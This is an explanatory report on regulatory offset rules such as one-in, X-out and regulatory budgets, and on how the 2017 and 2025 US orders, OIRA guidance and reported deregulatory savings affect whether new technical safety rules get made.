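# How regulatory offset rules affect whether new safety regulation gets made

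## What is a regulatory offset rule, and why do governments adopt one?

A regulatory offset rule requires a government body to match each new regulation by removing existing regulations, existing regulatory costs, or both. In the most common form, one-in, one-out, a ministry that wants to add £1 million a year to the costs of business must cut £1 million a year from the cost of existing rules. Some governments set a higher ratio, such as Britain's former one-in, three-out rule. A US presidential order of January 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one. Writers call all such rules "one-in, X-out".

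A regulatory budget, a closely related device, caps the total cost that an agency's new rules may impose in a period, usually a year, net of savings from rules it removes. A cap of zero works much like a one-in, one-out rule that counts cost. Broughel (2021), in *The Regulatory Budget in Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to the economist Robert Crandall and to a bill that Senator Lloyd Bentsen, a Democrat, introduced in 1978, when politicians of both US parties suspected that regulation was contributing to stagflation. No US president put a regulatory budget into force until 2017.

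### What officials count

How strictly an offset rule limits new regulation depends on what officials count, as technical safety regulation shows. Such regulation sets how people must build, test or maintain things so that they do not injure anyone. For example, a rule might limit the gap between the bars of a baby's cot so that an infant's head cannot pass through, or require landlords to fit a smoke alarm in every rented flat and record a yearly test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm rule costs landlords £9 million a year for the alarms and £1 million a year for the records, and prevents deaths, injuries and fire damage worth £40 million a year.

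If officials count the number of rules and the ratio is ten to one, the agency must name ten old rules to offset the alarm rule, whatever their size. If they count direct cost to business, the agency must find savings of £10 million a year, or £20 million under one-in, two-out. If they count only administrative burden, meaning the cost of recording, reporting and proving compliance, the required savings fall to £1 million.

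An offset rule that only counts regulations can encourage bad trades. Hahn and Renda (2017), in *Understanding Regulatory Innovation*, give the example of an agency that removes two cheap, harmless rules to add a single onerous one. Counting can also become very literal. Ohio requires its agencies to remove two "restrictions" for each one they add, and identifies restrictions by words such as "shall" and "must". The entries Broughel reproduces from one department's inventory include a sentence stating that certain definitions "shall apply".

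Cost is a more meaningful unit but harder to estimate, and many governments count only the part that is easiest to estimate. *Regulatory offsetting in advanced democracies* (Steinebach, Hinterleitner and Fernández-i-Marín, 2024) found 18 national schemes among the members and candidate members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Five of the 18 cover only administrative burden, although paperwork is often a minor share of what a rule costs. A government can also count an "out" without repealing a rule. Ted Gayer, Robert Litan and Philip Wallach observed in a 2017 Brookings Institution report (quoted in Renda's *Regulatory Budgeting*, 2022) that British offsets often kept the requirement but made it cheaper to meet, for instance by simplifying a filing so that a firm no longer needed a lawyer.

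### The contrast with a cost-benefit test

Many governments already had a cost-benefit test for new rules. Officials estimate what a rule would do to everyone it affects, put money values on as much of this as they can, and ask whether the rule does more good than harm. The smoke-alarm rule passes easily, with £40 million of benefit against £10 million of cost. An official applying an offset rule checks only whether the agency has offset the £10 million cost, and doesn't count the £40 million benefit.

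South Korea does both calculations, which Renda compares. In the full impact analysis, officials add up the benefits to the regulated parties, the general public and the government, then subtract the costs to all of them. In the offset account, they count only the direct benefit to the regulated parties minus the direct cost to them, so they leave out the benefit to a tenant who escapes a fire.

The two tests can therefore give opposite results, both when a rule is proposed and when it is repealed. An agency may have to shelve the alarm rule, worth a net £30 million a year, because it cannot find an offset. If a later government repeals the rule, its offset account shows a saving of £10 million a year, although the country is £30 million a year worse off.

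Anthony Campau, who was chief of staff at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, disputes that this happened under the 2017 order. In *Regulatory Budgeting in the U.S. Federal Government*, Campau (2022) argues that the order left the older cost-benefit requirements in place, so an agency that wanted to repeal a significant rule still had to account for the lost benefits. This is a good answer on repeals, though Campau says agencies could withdraw guidance without a cost-benefit analysis if it had never had one. The argument is weaker for new rules because an agency that showed large net benefits still needed offsets, and Campau himself calls the complaint about benefits "partially valid".

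### The main regimes

| Where | From | Basic requirement | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2011 | One-in, one-out, by direct cost to business | Two-out from 2013, then three-out; since abolished |
| Canada | 2012 | One-for-one, by administrative burden | Statute in April 2015 |
| Germany | 2015 | One-in, one-out, by recurring compliance cost to business | Still in place in 2024 |
| United States | 2017 | Two old rules for each new one, and a cap on net cost | Revoked in January 2021 |
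| European Union | 2021 | One-in, one-out, with offsets for administrative cost | First announced in 2019 |
| United States | 2025 | Ten old rules for each new one, and net cost significantly below zero | Covers fiscal year 2025 and later years |

Some of these dates depend on which event an author picks. Steinebach and colleagues date Britain's move to three-out to 2015, whereas Renda says the government announced it in March 2016. The Canadian government was committed to its rule about three years before Parliament made it law. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised one-in, one-out in 2019, and the Commission began to introduce it in 2021. The 2024 list of 18 schemes still includes the United States, although President Biden had already revoked the 2017 order.

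President Trump revived the American scheme on 31 January 2025. His order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), presents the ten-for-one requirement as a way to control the cost of planned regulations through a budgeting process. Under the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), the ten-for-one requirement and the cap on cost are separate, and agencies must meet both.

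### The case for

The first argument is that an offset rule gives officials a reason to review old rules, because they must do so before adding a new one. Officials otherwise gain little by reopening an old rule, and economists have long suspected them of preferring new ones. In Hahn and Renda's summary of the theory, officials may pursue larger budgets, prestige or authority, and those in an agency with a single mission may give their own problem too much weight against everyone else's, which the US judge Stephen Breyer called tunnel vision. Looking back over two decades of national schemes, Renda gives them more credit for making officials more aware of costs and readier to review existing rules than for the savings they produced.

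Supporters also argue that costs accumulate. Agencies assess each new rule separately, but firms have to comply with all of them at once. The average number of environmental regulations in OECD countries quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s, according to research that Steinebach and colleagues cite, and the average EU legal act grew from 25 articles in the early 1990s to more than 75 in 2021. These figures measure the volume of regulation, not whether it is excessive, but they show why a government might want some check on the total as well as on each new rule.

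Another argument for offset rules is that an agency with a limit on the costs it may impose should choose the rules that do the most good per pound, much as a ministry with a fixed budget should fund its best programmes first. Broughel finds this reasoning throughout the literature on regulatory budgets since 1980. Hahn and Renda are doubtful, because a cap does not require an agency to rank its rules by net benefit. The agency could just as easily use its allowance on whatever a minister, a court or a vocal constituency wanted most.

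### The case against

Opponents mainly object that offset rules leave out the benefits of regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein devoted a 2020 article to this criticism of the 2017 order. Hahn and Renda add that most schemes also define costs too narrowly to capture a policy's full cost to society. In 2017 they found that none of the countries they reviewed had demonstrated a gain in economic efficiency. Such a gain would be hard to demonstrate because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the offset rule.

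Unusually, Broughel defends the omission. He points out that in a typical cost-benefit analysis, most of the costs are things people trade in markets, such as the money landlords spend, while most of the benefits, such as better health, are not. Owners can reinvest money and let the returns compound, but nobody can reinvest a year of good health. He judges policies over the very long run, giving a pound the same weight whoever receives it and whenever it arrives, and prefers the policy whose gains eventually overtake the other's and stay ahead.

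The smoke alarm example shows how much the result depends on those assumptions. Suppose landlords spend £10 million once on alarms that then prevent £40 million of harm every year for ever. If they had instead invested the money at 5 percent and reinvested every return, the yearly yield would pass £40 million after about 90 years, and the investment would win on Broughel's criterion. But an analyst who discounts the future at the same 5 percent values the alarms' benefits at £800 million today, against a cost of £10 million. The argument also needs a cleaner division between the columns than there is, since people who survive fires go on to earn and invest. Broughel also accepts that harms outside markets may compound when the risks are catastrophic, which is a large exception for safety rules.

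A more practical objection is that governments do not know what their old rules cost. Britain spent more than £15 million on measuring a baseline and the EU spent €20 million on mapping 43 directives, but neither got reliable figures. Renda writes that consultants resorted to "acrobatic guesstimates". Several governments have since given up on baselines and set their targets by political choice. In the United States, agencies took about 275 significant regulatory actions a year between 1994 and 2016. Hahn and Renda put the stock of such rules in the thousands and note that analysts would have to redo the cost estimates regularly as conditions changed.

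Counting rules avoids that expense, which is why most of the US states with regulatory budgets do it. But the count may not reflect changes that a business would notice. Virginia set its professional licensing department a target of cutting 25 percent of its discretionary requirements, and the department reported a cut of 26.9 percent. Broughel shows that the number of these requirements fell only from 1,984 to 1,951. The department earned most of its credit by simplifying requirements, which probably reduced the burden on the people it licenses, though nobody measured by how much.

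Supporters and critics of offset rules disagree less than one might expect about the ratio of old rules removed to new rules made. Hahn and Renda write, "Reducing the number of regulations is not a social good." They think governments could get the same economic result at lower cost without the count, though they allow that it may help to win political support and change habits inside agencies. Campau calls the two-for-one count the minor part of the 2017 order and the cost cap the major part. Broughel thinks such counts are most useful for communication. None of them derives a ratio of two, three or ten from an estimate of how many old rules are redundant. Renda finds that governments with higher ratios tired of them because the easy savings run out.

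The ratio's appeal is largely political, since any voter can understand "one in, two out". Steinebach and colleagues tested what predicts adoption, using yearly data on OECD members and candidates from 2000 to 2022. The odds of adoption were about 75 percent lower when left-wing parties' share of the cabinet was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th. The odds were considerably higher for countries that traded closely with others that already had a scheme. Economic crises made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that governments adopt offsets in response to them. These effect sizes are rough because there were only 18 adopters. The same factors did not explain how strict a scheme was, so a government's politics is a poor predictor of how much its offset rule will constrain it.

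### Why safety rules are vulnerable

The costs of a technical safety rule come early and fall on identifiable people and businesses. Landlords pay for alarms in the first year, and each knows the amount, so their trade association can send the ministry a total. A cot manufacturer can calculate exactly what new tooling will cost. The benefit is that accidents are prevented. No one can identify the family that would have died in a fire, not even the family itself, so nobody writes to the ministry on its behalf. A cost-benefit analyst can correct for this by estimating the number of deaths avoided, but an offset account does not include that estimate.

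Most of the cost of such a rule pays for the safety itself. Renda explains that firms meet health and environmental standards by spending on equipment and training, so he would limit offsets to "unnecessary" costs, which regulators could remove without losing any of the benefit. In the alarm rule, up to £1 million of record-keeping costs might qualify, and the other £9 million would not. A scheme limited to paperwork would count only the record-keeping, while one based on direct cost to business would count the full £10 million.

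Some legislators have tried to deal with this by exempting certain rules. Texas's 2017 one-in, one-out law exempts any rule necessary to protect the health, safety and welfare of residents. Broughel, who would like regulatory budgets to apply more broadly, thinks this wording may give regulators considerable room to avoid the offset requirement.

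## What must a new US safety rule do to pass the ten-for-one order?

Suppose a US agency wants to require guards on a type of workshop press. The guards cost firms $80 million a year and prevent deaths and injuries worth $150 million a year (both figures invented), so the rule passes a cost-benefit test by $70 million. It must also satisfy Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order of January 2025, and M-25-20, the March 2025 memorandum in which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) explained how agencies should comply. The agency drafts the rule and finds existing rules to remove, but most of the discretion lies with OIRA and the Director of its parent agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is the president's budget office. When OIRA published its *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), Mark Paoletta, a general counsel, was performing the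 OIRA Administrator's duties by delegation.

### A place on the Unified Agenda

The press rule first needs an entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation. Under the White House order, an agency needs the Director's approval to add a rule to the Agenda or remove one, unless the law requires otherwise. The agency also cannot issue a rule that is missing from the latest edition, unless the law requires the rule or the Director has approved it in writing beforehand. The Director can therefore stop the press rule before anyone has estimated its cost.

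This means the Agenda's timetable can delay a new rule. Agencies are supposed to publish the Agenda twice a year, but Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, reports that the administration appears to have chosen a single edition for 2026, which came out in early July. According to *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, the previous edition, for spring 2025, was also months late. An agency that thinks of a rule just after one edition may have to wait most of a year for the next or ask for written approval. The 2026 edition contains 3,954 actions, 1,119 of them new, but outsiders can't tell how many entries the Director refused.

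An agency that only wants to question the industry can do so without any offsets, because the order's requirements begin with the formal proposal.

### The significance decision

OIRA decides whether the rule is significant under Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that still governs federal rulemaking. A rule can qualify by having an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or by materially harming such things as jobs, the environment, or public health or safety. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) repeats this test beside its entries. A rule can also qualify by raising novel legal or policy issues, whatever its economic effect.

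The press rule costs less than $100 million a year, but OIRA would very probably still find it significant. The test concerns a rule's effect on the economy, which includes the $150 million a year of harm the rule prevents.

Under the White House memorandum, an agency must get OIRA's decision on whether a rule is significant before publishing it. If OIRA treats a rule as minor at the proposal stage but significant at the final stage, the agency needs offsets it had not planned for. Significant guidance that imposes costs also needs offsets, so an agency can't avoid them by issuing such a requirement as guidance. The Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires independent regulators, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, to submit their rules for the same decision at every stage.

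### Ten removals

When it proposes the press rule, the agency must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal. These need not be on the same scale as the rule. Only a final action that is significant and costs more than zero needs offsets, but any final action with a total cost below zero can supply one, even if it only cancels a guidance document or shortens a form. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives two reasons for the difference: significant rules impose most of the costs that anyone can quantify, and credit for small removals encourages agencies to look for them.

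OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, the official list for fiscal 2025 (the year to 30 September 2025), shows how broad the category is. It includes the end of the policy that made airline passengers take off their shoes and the cancellation of a Coast Guard circular on towing drilling rigs. The Forest Service received separate credits for different regional versions of its handbook chapter on grazing fees.

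An agency can earn some credits without repealing a rule. If Congress overturns a rule, the agency can generally count that as a removal. An action that permits something new can also count, which is how the Food and Drug Administration earned credit for allowing a food colouring made from butterfly pea flowers. An agency may also count the formal withdrawal of a significant proposal from before President Trump's inauguration, though this counts only as a removal and adds no savings. A regulator could therefore abandon one proposed safety rule and use it as one of the ten removals for another.

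Cancelling guidance is usually much quicker than repealing a codified rule. The Supreme Court has held, in a passage quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*, that an agency must repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it, so repealing ten codified rules could take ten rulemakings. OIRA has shortened its own part of the process. Its *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* sets a presumptive review limit of 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. A significant new rule can spend 90 days in review, plus an extension of up to 30, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*.

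The agency doesn't have to name the ten removals in the notice that announces the press rule. It can't cite the need for offsets as a reason for repealing anything, so each repeal needs its own justification. This protects the repeals in court, but it also keeps readers of the notices from knowing which repeals made room for which rule.

OIRA may refuse the credits if an agency splits one repeal into several to collect more of them. It may also count a new rule as more than one if the agency packs unrelated requirements into it so that it needs only ten removals.

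### The cost account

Ten removals satisfy the count, and they can be trivial. The agency must separately find savings to match the press rule's cost. It converts each cost and saving into a present value, the lump sum today that is worth as much as the stream of future payments, using a discount rate of 7 percent. OIRA assumes that the payments never end, unless the agency offers a specific and credible reason for a different period. For a constant yearly cost, the calculation is then a single division:

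$80 million ÷ 0.07 = $1.14 billion

The agency can't deduct the $150 million a year of prevented harm from the rule's cost. It also can't deduct the hospital bills that the guards prevent, if agencies have traditionally classed such savings as benefits. Under the same convention, an agency that repeals a safety rule doesn't subtract the extra hospital bills from its savings.

OIRA states present values as of 2024, so later costs count for less. If firms start paying in 2027, each $80 million counts as about $65 million and the total falls to roughly $933 million. OIRA discounts savings the same way. A permanent saving of $80 million a year starting in 2027 would exactly offset the rule's cost, and one starting in 2026 would exceed it by about $65 million.

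Temporary savings offset much less. In OIRA's example, a one-year delay to a reporting requirement saves firms $200 million once, which is counted as $14 million a year. Delaying another $80 million rule by a year would cover only 7 percent of the offset for the press rule.

Old equipment rules are also a poor source of savings. Agencies may count only the costs that firms would otherwise bear after a repeal takes effect, not money already spent. If firms fitted guards to a different machine ten years ago, repealing that requirement would save them maintenance and replacement costs but not the original purchase. An agency will probably find larger savings by repealing a yearly paperwork requirement or a recent rule whose costs are mostly still to come. For a recent rule, however, it generally cannot claim more than the cost it originally forecast.

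Agencies can bank both removals and savings, and neither expires. Each cabinet department has a single account, so savings from one office can offset the cost of a rule from another, and the order doesn't require the two to be on related subjects. In 2026 the Department of Labor, which regulates workplace machinery, finished a rule that relaxes disability-employment requirements for federal contractors. The American Action Forum's *Another Up-and-Down Week* (2026), part of the think tank's weekly count of regulatory costs, puts the saving at about $86 million a year. If OIRA treated that saving as permanent, it would be worth about $1.23 billion before any adjustment for the starting date, enough to offset the cost of the press guards.

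The same department would have struggled a year earlier. For fiscal 2025, OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* credits Labor with 26 removals, enough for two new rules, but its savings round to zero. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had neither removals nor savings, while the Treasury saved almost $129 billion. Before sending its rule for review, an agency that runs short can ask the Director in writing for another agency's surplus removals. The Director consults the agency that would supply them, then decides whether the transfer is appropriate.

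Whether $1.14 billion in savings is enough also depends on the Director. In fiscal 2025 each agency's net cost had to be "significantly less than zero", so it had to save more than its new rules cost. From fiscal 2026 the Director sets each agency a yearly cost allowance, which may be positive or negative. If the press rule were the agency's only new rule, it would need about $640 million in savings under an allowance of plus $500 million, and $1.64 billion under an allowance of minus $500 million. OIRA wrote in *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* that the 2026 allowances "will be released in the future". Without them, outsiders cannot work out how much a safety regulator must save to issue a new rule.

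A high cost doesn't necessarily stop a rule. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a renewable fuel rule that was then the costliest regulatory action under the order. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) put the combined cost of the year's four regulatory actions to that point at $41.6 billion. The press rule would add less than 3 percent to that total.

### Review, publication and the year-end check

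OIRA's review is the government's last easy chance to hold back the press rule. The agency must still show that the rule's benefits justify its costs, which it can do, and it should already have requested any exemption. The published notice must identify the rule as a regulatory action under the order.

By the end of the fiscal year, the agency must have completed ten removals for each regulatory action and kept within its allowance, so a new rule can take effect before its offsets do. An agency that misses either target has 30 days to send the Director a plan for catching up, and OMB may recommend further steps, such as asking the public for ideas. The White House memorandum has no procedure for cancelling the new rule and gives outsiders no right to enforce its terms in court. If the agency were two removals short, a press manufacturer could not use the memorandum to overturn the rule.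 OIRA and the Director enforce the requirement almost entirely by blocking rules before they are issued.

### Exemptions and the waiver power

The order's definition of a regulation excludes rules that concern any "military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs, or immigration-related function" of the federal government, and rules on "agency organization, management, or personnel". The Director may exempt any other rule or category, and must exempt those that "impose minimal costs or burdens on the private sector".

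The Director must also exempt a rule if the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy requests it, and the White House order sets no conditions for such a request. Separately, an agency may not exceed its yearly cap "unless required by law or approved in writing by the Director". A safety rule with no offsets could therefore go ahead if one of these officials wanted it.

The memorandum limits the national security exemption to rules whose main direct benefit in the cost-benefit analysis is national or homeland security. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public notice and comment, so a security rule that goes through that process would not qualify.

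Other grounds mostly delay the offset requirement. In an emergency, including a critical health or safety emergency, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the offsets later. OIRA may fully exempt a rule with tiny costs, but its example of such a cost is $50,000 in present value, and the press rule costs more than 20,000 times as much. In a footnote to its accounting methods, OIRA later added a possible exemption for rules that produce large federal budget savings. American Action Forum's *Major Swings in Cost Savings and Added Paperwork* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services used this exemption in 2026 for a health insurance rule that adds 18.6 million hours of paperwork a year.

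The grounds that agencies use most have little to do with safety. Of the 59 completed major rules in the 2026 Agenda, Dobkin counts 18 that were fully or partly exempt, almost as many as the 20 deregulatory ones. (A major rule is one likely to have effects of $100 million or more a year.) The inventory from CEI also contains 18 exempt rules:

| Subject of the exempt rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Medicare payments, premiums and deductibles | 6 |
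| Farm aid | 4 |
| Immigration and border control | 3 |
| Conditions on foreign aid | 3 |
| Yearly hunting limits for migratory birds | 2 |

None of them sets a technical safety standard. The inventory includes a vehicle-safety rule labeled "regulatory", on rear seat belt reminders, but the highway safety agency published it in early January 2025, before the order, so it is not an example of a safety rule offset by ten removals. The label "exempt" doesn't show the grounds for exemption, so a request from the chief of staff would not be visible in the Agenda.

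### When a safety rule counts as deregulation

A safety rule can avoid the offset requirement without an exemption if the agency classifies it as deregulatory. The clearest case is a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in January 2026 and signed in July. Under *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), aircraft operators must upgrade the instruments that measure height above the ground to withstand interference from new wireless services. Large airlines have until the end of 2030 and most other operators until October 2034.

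The upgrades will cost operators between $336 million and $496 million a year, according to American Action Forum's *A Curious “Deregulatory” Cost-adding Rule* (2026), and rebates from the winners of a spectrum auction should cover much of this. The FAA labelled its proposal "regulatory" but the final rule "deregulatory", because the rule "enables safe wireless access" to the new band. Under the first label, the rule would have required removing ten existing rules and finding about $5.9 billion in savings, based on the middle of the cost range and OIRA's usual assumption that costs continue indefinitely.

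The White House memorandum gives some support to the FAA's reasoning, because it lets a rule that makes a new activity possible earn credit for the value of that activity. The FAA argues that nobody would bid for the spectrum without the upgrades. However, American Action Forum found no further explanation of the new label in the rule. The press rule could not earn this credit, because guards protect workers but do not open a new market.

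The Department of Education gave the same label to a student lending rule that adds $37.2 million a year in costs, and claimed a net saving of $11.1 million. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) found no calculation behind the claim. Two doubtful labels don't show a general practice, but they show that OIRA's view of what counts as a cost can matter more than the size of the cost.

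An agency can also combine a new requirement with related savings. If the press rule also ended a yearly inspection of the same machines that costs firms $85 million a year, it would save a net $5 million a year, or about $71 million in present value. The whole rule would then normally count as deregulatory, so it would need no offsets and could serve as one of the ten removals for another rule. The two parts must belong together logically, and OIRA may decide to count them separately.

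### If the rule is minor, or Congress requires it

If OIRA found that the press rule was not significant, the $1.14 billion would not count, and the agency would need no removals or savings. The rule would still need its place on the Agenda. OIRA is unlikely to make that finding for a rule with these figures, but it might for a version that covered only a quarter of the presses, cost $20 million a year and prevented $37.5 million a year of harm. The agency would then avoid the offset requirement but give up net benefits of $52.5 million a year. It could not safely recover them by issuing four small rules, because the memorandum tells agencies not to break up a cohesive regulation to improve their ratio.

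Despite the phrase "unless required by law", a statute can delay the offsets but does not remove the need for them. OIRA treats a rule as required by statute only if Congress has set both an explicit requirement and an explicit timeframe, so an instruction to regulate presses with no date would not qualify. If a deadline is close, the agency may issue the rule without its offsets, but it must find them as soon as practicable afterwards. OIRA also measures the cost against a world without the statute, so the full $80 million a year counts even though Congress left the agency no choice. The total is still ten removals and $1.14 billion.

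The extra time may not cover requirements the agency chooses to add. Suppose Congress requires guards that cost $50 million a year, and the agency adds training that costs $30 million a year. The training would cost about $429 million in present value, and OIRA could require the agency to offset that amount before issuing the rule. The agency would then have a reason to require only the guards.

Some statutes forbid an agency to consider cost when it sets a standard. Under the White House memorandum, the agency must still obey such a statute, but it will generally have to offset the standard's cost through actions under other laws. Rules that Congress requires can therefore use up removals and savings that the agency might have needed for a safety rule it chose to make.

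## Which US rules were cut under the two-for-one and ten-for-one orders?

Under both Trump orders, agencies reported more removals and larger savings than the orders required. A few very large rules seem to have produced most of the savings. Most of the removals were small amendments, delays, cancelled guidance, or text that no longer applied to anyone. Two of the three largest repeals since 2025 removed health protections, but the administration's reasons for them had little to do with finding offsets.

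### The two-for-one years, 2017 to 2021

Executive Order 13771, the two-for-one order of January 2017, also capped each agency's net regulatory cost. OIRA reported net savings of $8.1 billion for fiscal 2017, $23.4 billion for 2018, $13.4 billion for 2019 and $144 billion for 2020. These total $188.9 billion, according to American Action Forum's *The Legacy of the Regulatory Budget* (2021). OIRA published a higher total of $198.6 billion, apparently after adjusting for inflation. All these figures are present values, so $188.9 billion is equivalent to saving about $13 billion a year indefinitely.

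Fiscal 2020 accounts for $144 billion, three-quarters of the total. OIRA listed the actions it counted but didn't publish a value for each, so outsiders can only partly reconstruct that figure. The Department of Transportation saved about $100 billion over the whole period, more than any other agency. Most of that probably came from the Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient Vehicles Rule, which the department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in spring 2020 to relax fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas standards for new cars and light trucks. The Department of Homeland Security added $38.9 billion in net costs in fiscal 2020, mostly through restrictions on immigration, so the other agencies must have saved about $183 billion that year. The 2025 order exempts immigration rules, so such costs would no longer reduce the reported saving.

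The official accounts stop in September 2020. American Action Forum estimates that rules finished between then and President Biden's inauguration added a net $33.9 billion in costs, which would reduce the total savings for President Trump's first term to between $155 billion and $164.7 billion. The accounts also leave out exempt rules and the rules of independent agencies. Across all the federal rules in American Action Forum's database, regulatory costs rose by an average of $10 billion a year during the term.

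By the end of fiscal 2020, OIRA had recorded 538 deregulatory actions and 97 regulatory ones, a ratio of 5.5 to one. The deregulatory count includes removals of any size, but the regulatory count includes only significant new rules. Counting only significant actions on both sides gives 240 to 97, or 2.5 to one, according to administration figures cited in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A provisional look at the Trump 2.0 deregulation record* (2025). Agencies therefore narrowly met the two-for-one requirement even on the stricter count.

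Analysts who went through the lists found many entries that were not repeals. Campau, who helped to run the system, sets out and answers the objections of these critics, who included the law professor Cary Coglianese and the public policy scholar Stuart Shapiro. Their first complaint was that most of the removals were minor while most of the new rules were significant, a criticism Campau calls "more penetrating than anticipated". From fiscal 2018, OIRA also published a like-for-like figure that compared only significant actions. That year it reported twelve removals for every new rule on the broad count and four on the like-for-like one.

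Some of the listed reforms had begun under President Obama. Campau replies that agencies still had to take important steps to finish them, and that OIRA had no reason to discourage a sensible reform just because an earlier president had started it. That is a fair reason to finish the reforms, but the order did not prompt them, so the totals overstate its effect.

Other entries only postponed a rule. Campau cites the Labor Department's delay of its fiduciary rule, which set duties for people who advise on retirement savings. The delay let firms put off real spending, and OIRA credited savings from a delay only if the agency had published an analysis supporting them.

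Agencies also got credit for withdrawing proposals that had never taken effect, though the withdrawals didn't count as savings. Campau argues that these proposals might otherwise have sat untouched for years until a later administration rushed them through. But if the proposal was a safety rule, the agency got credit for making that rule less likely to return.

Congress had repealed some of the rules on the lists under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent rules by a simple majority. Campau concedes that these repeals took agencies far less work than repealing rules themselves, but says the savings were real. The administration also wanted a strong start. Campau concedes the most on transparency, and recommends that future regulatory budgets publish the cost or saving of each action. OIRA did not publish these figures in 2025.

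### Fiscal 2025: 646 removals and $211.8 billion

OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in the first eight months of President Trump's second term, a ratio of 129 to one, with a net saving of $211.8 billion. The White House (2025) said this was more than $600 per American and exceeded the savings of the entire first term. At OIRA's 7 percent discount rate, that lump sum is equivalent to a little over $42 a year per person.

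Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government compiles its binding rules. The other 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). The center says most of the 218 removed leftover rules from programmes that had already ended. The Department of Agriculture, for example, took credit for cutting several tobacco rules although Congress had ended the programmes more than 20 years earlier.

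The agencies with the longest lists often saved very little. The Department of Transportation reported 78 deregulatory actions with a combined saving of $23 million, and the Department of Agriculture 73 with a saving of $136 million. Eighteen agencies, which together supplied 278 of the 646 actions, produced about 0.1 percent of the money. Three departments produced 92 percent of it:

| Department | Deregulatory actions | Net saving ($ billion) |
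|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 118 | 128.6 |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 47.7 |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | 19.3 |
| All other agencies | 456 | 16.2 |

Most entries on the Treasury's list are notices in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declared old tax guidance obsolete. The IRS said it chose many of these documents because they "no longer provide useful information". Some concerned the tax provision on "collapsible corporations", which Congress repealed in 2013. The Treasury supplied 61 percent of the government's savings, and the center reasonably asks how cancelling guidance that nobody was following could save so much.

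Most likely, the tax notices saved almost nothing and the savings came from another action. The center writes that none of the Treasury's 118 actions was a rulemaking, but OIRA's list includes a March 2025 interim final rule from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, titled *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). An earlier rule had required millions of companies to report to FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them, to make it harder for criminals to hide money behind shell companies. The 2025 rule exempted companies formed in the United States from that requirement.

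American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), a review of the year's published rules, estimates that the ownership rule alone saves $84.0 billion. The Treasury's $128.6 billion also converts to almost exactly $9.0 billion a year, which looks more like a single estimate than the sum of 118 estimates. If obsolete tax notices had made up the $44.6 billion difference, they would have been costing taxpayers about $3.1 billion a year. More plausibly, OIRA's assumption that savings last forever raised the value of the ownership rule. If so, the savings came from the ownership rule, which was a real change in the law, and the tax notices just added to the Treasury's count. Only the Treasury's worksheets could confirm this, and OIRA has not published any.

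The $47.7 billion from Homeland Security is harder to explain. The center attributes the problem to two entries, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards and the online tool companies used to comply with them. The standards required plants that held dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorists. Congress let the legal authority for them expire in July 2023, so firms had been free of the requirement for almost two years when the department claimed savings for cancelling it. A repeal saves only future costs, so cancelling a lapsed programme should have saved almost nothing unless the department assumed Congress would revive it.

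Both chemical entries have numbers in the format the government uses for approved forms, which suggests that the department cancelled paperwork approvals. Nobody outside government can say how much of the $47.7 billion total, equivalent to $3.3 billion a year, they represent. The same list of 32 actions includes the end of the shoes-off policy at airports, and American Action Forum suspects that OIRA attached an ad hoc estimate to that change. The chemical plants lost a security requirement when Congress failed to renew the law, 18 months before the ten-for-one order was issued.

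Most of the $19.3 billion in savings that Health and Human Services counted came from programmes that were still running. The center's main example is the yearly Medicare Advantage rule, which it describes as a routine update that the department counted as a saving. That example is doubtful because American Action Forum lists the same rule among the costliest of 2025, at $0.8 billion, and the rule may be one of the department's two regulatory actions.

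OIRA appears to have relaxed its standard of evidence since Trump's first term. By Campau's account, OIRA refused during that term to credit savings from cancelled guidance unless a written public analysis supported them. In fiscal 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported $5.6 billion in savings from a list made up mostly of forms, internal directives and procurement memos. American Action Forum's *The Deregulation Scorecard* (2026) notes that the official claim is hard to check because it includes items that agencies never published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices.

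American Action Forum's own tally for calendar 2025 covers only published rules with a measurable economic effect. Agencies labelled 40 of these deregulatory and 3 regulatory, so they met the ten-for-one requirement without counting guidance. All final rules together saved a net $129.7 billion, but they would have added a net $9.4 billion in costs without the ownership rule and the repeal of nursing home staffing standards, which saved $55.1 billion.

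One of the five regulatory actions in the official accounts was an EPA rule that set water quality standards to protect fish and other aquatic life in the Delaware River. American Action Forum puts its cost at $2.3 billion. EPA still ended the year with a net saving of $485 million, so an agency with large enough savings could issue an expensive protective rule in the order's first year.

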